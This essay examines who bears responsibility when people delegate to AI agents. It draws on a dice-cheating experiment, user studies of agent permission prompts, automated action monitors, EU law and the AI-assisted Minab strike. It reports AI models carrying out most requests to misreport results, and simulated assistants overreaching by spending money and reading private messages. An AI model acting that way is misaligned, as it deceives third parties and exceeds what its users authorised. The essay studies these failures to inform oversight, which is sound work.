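An operator who wants a reactor held at 80 degrees enters that number and its limits, while someone who asks a coding agent to repair an online shop's payment page names a result and leaves the agent to find the steps. The agent reads files, changes code and runs tests. It may ask for permission before some steps, such as running a command or connecting to the internet. The person can approve or refuse, interrupt the agent, or turn off the permission requests. The agent has taken over much of the planning and diagnosing in Sheridan's list of six functions, while the person still monitors and intervenes.

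A reactor controller does the same few things every day, so its operator can learn how it behaves, but an AI agent may do the same task differently each time. The number the operator sets also defines the correct result, whereas an instruction such as "Repair the payment page" leaves open whether the agent may delete an old database in the process. If it does, the user can truthfully say that nobody asked for the deletion.

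Unlike a valve controller, an AI agent can ask what its user meant. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

### Telling a machine to cheat

The Kyoto paper warned that computer users might feel the machine was in control and disclaim accountability for the results. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar concern with a dice game. Each of 597 Americans watched ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Reporting all ten rolls honestly earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60, so lying could add at most 25 cents.

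Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Those who delegated gave their instructions in one of three ways.

| Arrangement | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Chose which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Picked one of three sets of sample reports for the program to imitate | About 50% |
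| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a repeat with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, about half did, and their honesty rates were much the same.

Someone who turns the dial towards profit never has to state a lie, and Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating easier on the conscience. The scoring exaggerates the contrast a little because it counted anyone who set the dial even one notch away from full accuracy as a partial cheat, but the main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead. People may also take a dial with "profit" at one end as a sign that profit is an acceptable aim.

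The result for rules surprised the researchers. These participants had to spell out the lie, such as reporting a six whenever the die showed a one. Vagueness therefore cannot explain why a smaller share of them were honest than of those who reported for themselves. Perhaps lying was easier because the program would do the reporting, or because a form asking what to report for each roll made lying look like one of the options.

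In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for an AI model and some for another person. In the dice game, they were no more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person. In a tax version, they intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of their income, slightly less than the 85.0 percent they intended people to declare.

The larger difference was in how often people and AI models followed the instructions. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for outright cheating, though they lost money by refusing. In the dice game, three of the four AI models complied with 98 percent of such requests and the fourth with 79 percent. A subordinate who may refuse is a check on a dishonest boss, and using these models mostly removed that check. The best remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions.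 The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

People do not always behave worse when they delegate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* studies a game in which everyone risks a loss unless the group contributes enough, and reports more cooperation when people let artificial agents play for them. But it also cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person.

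The dice experiments support part of Sheridan's claim by showing that handing a task to a machine can change how people behave, and that the way they give instructions matters a great deal. They do not show that people felt the machine was in control. Participants who chose "maximize profit" were using the program to get what they wanted, not being lulled by it. Köbis and colleagues also asked about moral emotions after the task and found no clear pattern. People asked humans and machines to cheat at similar rates in the dice game, so some of the effect may come from delegation itself, as the earlier experiment on people who give orders suggested.

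### How closely people check

A user who gives a vague goal could still take responsibility later by examining what the agent proposes to do. Claude Code used to ask for approval of individual actions by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone proves little, since most requests concern safe, routine commands. Anthropic therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

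Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. The testers also had none of their own code at risk. Yan (2026), who had no such product to promote, studied people from outside the software industry in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

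The 34 participants who had to decide on every action allowed 96 of the 238 that overreached, or 40 percent. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. Nearly all of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which some people would welcome without having asked for it. Excluding that action, the share falls to 32 percent. No real money or messages were involved, so these participants, too, had little reason to be careful.

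Another group of 35 could do some planning, in Sheridan's sense, by setting rules in advance. For actions such as spending money or deleting files, they could choose whether the assistant should act always, never or only after asking. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions it asked about. They blocked less overreach than the people who were asked to approve each action. All the groups reported a high degree of control, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how much control people exercised.

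Professional programmers describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Asked how they handled requests, 47.7 percent said they read them carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One explained that reading everything would defeat the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". These answers are self-reported, and the experiments suggest that people are, if anything, less careful than they say.

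Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Careful code review did not carry over to approvals, since 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote still often approved some actions without close review. Of the developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice, 70 percent often approved actions this way, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much developers used agents, though people who take more risks may also be more likely to hear about incidents. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were less careful than the rest about six of the seven types of action.

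One defense of the users is that they supervise in other ways. In Anthropic's usage data, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had not given up oversight, and that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters. Bainbridge's operators, who called for help when something went wrong, worked in much the same way.

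People's reasons for stepping in make this less reassuring. They most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People seem to pay more attention to whether they will get what they wanted than to what the agent does along the way. This would also explain why Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them but only 3 percent of its requests to act.

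### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose an agent sends its supervisor 200 requests in a working day. If the supervisor spends ten seconds on each, which is enough to read a short command, the requests take 33 minutes. Two minutes might be enough to open the file that the command would run and find out what it does, but the requests would then take 6 hours and 40 minutes. That would leave hardly any time for other work and probably cancel whatever the agent saved.

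Suppose also that two of each day's 200 requests are dangerous, and that the supervisor refuses dangerous ones as often as Anthropic's testers did. Then about 35 dangerous requests will be approved in a month of 20 working days. The agent's log will contain 4,000 requests, nearly all approved by the supervisor. Formally, the supervisor will have decided on each one, but for most of them will have had no time to form a view that could have differed from the agent's.

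Martin and his co-authors held in 1991 that responsibility requires knowledge and authority. The supervisor in the example has the authority to refuse anything, but no time to acquire the knowledge. More time would not always be enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request lacked information they needed. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the file contains.

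One solution is to spend more time on the riskiest requests. If the supervisor gives the ten riskiest requests two minutes each and the other 190 ten seconds each, the whole job takes 52 minutes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 percent said they already looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But they can judge the risk only from the wording of the request.

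Anthropic chose to take most of these decisions away from users. From August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most plans began in a mode where another program checks each action. This program blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. In the example, it would let through four or five a month instead of 35. That is much safer if the company's figures hold up in ordinary use, but nobody reviews individual actions beforehand. On Sheridan's scale, the agent has moved up from acting with approval to acting on its own unless a program blocks the action. If one of those four or five commands deletes a customer's records, the user, the employer and Anthropic each have some reason to blame the others. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

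### Who answers in law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help select employees or assess credit. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much. Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

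This is close to what Martin and his co-authors had asked for, and the warning about over-reliance could have come from Sheridan. Neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee in an hour. A company whose staff approve 200 recommendations at ten seconds each could argue that it has a trained person with the power to refuse, and a regulator could answer that such oversight is not effective.

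Nobody will settle that argument soon, because the EU has postponed the duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists human oversight among the obligations concerned. The Act does not cover military systems, and a programmer's coding agent will usually fall outside the high-risk class.

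Courts have had to apply older law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline suggested to a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. This fit the Kyoto warning, except that the company, rather than an operator, was disclaiming accountability. The tribunal rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay.

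In August 2025 a Miami jury decided a harder case, about a fatal crash in Florida in 2019. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached down for a phone he had dropped, and the car ran through a junction and killed a young woman standing beside a parked vehicle. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. The jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to him and one third to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million in damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Under Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, one would expect the driver to take all the blame. Neither this verdict nor the small-claims decision binds other courts, but in both cases the firm failed to shift all the responsibility to someone or something else.

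Mathematicians face a milder version of the same question when they argue about who is the author of a proof that an AI system found. Quanta Magazine reports in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

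An author gets credit but also has to answer for mistakes, and the candidates for authorship are not equally suited to both. Claude may be able to explain a proof better than anyone, but it has no career or reputation that would suffer from a false one. A company can withdraw a paper and pay for the damage even if none of its staff understood the proof. A person can both explain a proof and answer for it, but only after working to understand it, which the STOC conference's rule about videos is meant to ensure.

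### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission that reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent.

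Less than two weeks later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried reports that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault and that outdated target data was the probable cause. The school shares a block with buildings that the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard uses. Just Security describes those buildings as a lawful target and the school building's status as the main factual dispute.

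US forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. At the time, Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude.

Press reports describe several failures, mostly by people. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note, and the military's computer systems did not share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the targeting platform itself displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored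 them for "expediency". The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes further than the findings in the article, which list reliance on Palantir's system as one factor, alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm.

Palantir denies that any evidence shows its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep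 up.

These statements could all be true, and they leave open whether Maven picked out the school or merely passed on an entry from an old target list. Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the site fits either possibility. Nobody has established whether Claude had anything to do with this target, who approved it, or how long that person looked at it. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

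The speed of the campaign does not establish how carefully people checked the targets. Spending ten minutes of one person's time on each of 1,000 targets would take about 21 eight-hour shifts, which a large military headquarters could easily staff. If checking old intelligence took four hours per target, the work would take 500 shifts. Staff may also have checked many of the targets before the war began. If the reports are right, they suggest that people acted less carefully than the system's warnings called for. The reports contain nothing about whether anyone felt less responsible because a computer was involved, so the strike is no better evidence for a moral buffer than the Patriot cases were.

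Governments have answered such worries by promising that people will stay in charge. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that China's account included the phrase "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America pointed out that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Even a written agreement would require little, because the Minab strike would have complied with it if Petraeus is right about that strike.

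### A record and a person who answers

Some people think that AI will make responsibility clearer. Filler argues this about military systems in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. A commander under fire decides by memory, instinct and incomplete reports, and often cannot say afterwards which factor was decisive. A computer can store the information it used and the options it rejected. Filler argues that this record gives investigators the evidence to hold the commander to account. In his view, if nobody answers for what a machine did, the institution has chosen that outcome or let it happen.

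The dice experiments give him some support. People who had to write explicit rules were far more honest than people who turned a dial, and their rules also show exactly what they wanted. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. A boss can give an employee a spoken hint that leaves no record, but instructions to an AI model are usually saved.

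Filler separates traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. Organizations can have one without the other. If the press accounts of Minab are correct, the analyst's note and the warnings on the platform were both on record before the strike, but no one with the power to stop it read them or felt bound to act on them. The investigators' findings went to the military command responsible for the region in April and stayed unpublished. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, complains that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, submit to an independent audit and account publicly for such a disaster.

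Programmers have more modest records, and only 20 percent of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited what their agents did. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9 percent of respondents wanted audit logs or other lasting information. But 42.1 percent admitted that they sometimes skipped an agent's account of its reasoning because they were tired, short of time or faced with too much of it, and a longer log will not help people who already have too much to read.

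A log can also mislead. In the invented example, it shows that the supervisor approved about 35 dangerous commands in a month. An employer who wanted someone to blame could present only those lines and make the supervisor a moral crumple zone. But the log also shows when each request arrived and when the supervisor answered it. Anyone who compares the times will see 200 decisions a day at ten seconds each, and may ask who thought one person could make that many. Filler argues that as machines get faster, responsibility moves back to the people who set the limits and authorize the system's use. The times are evidence about those people too, provided that someone outside the organization can get the log.
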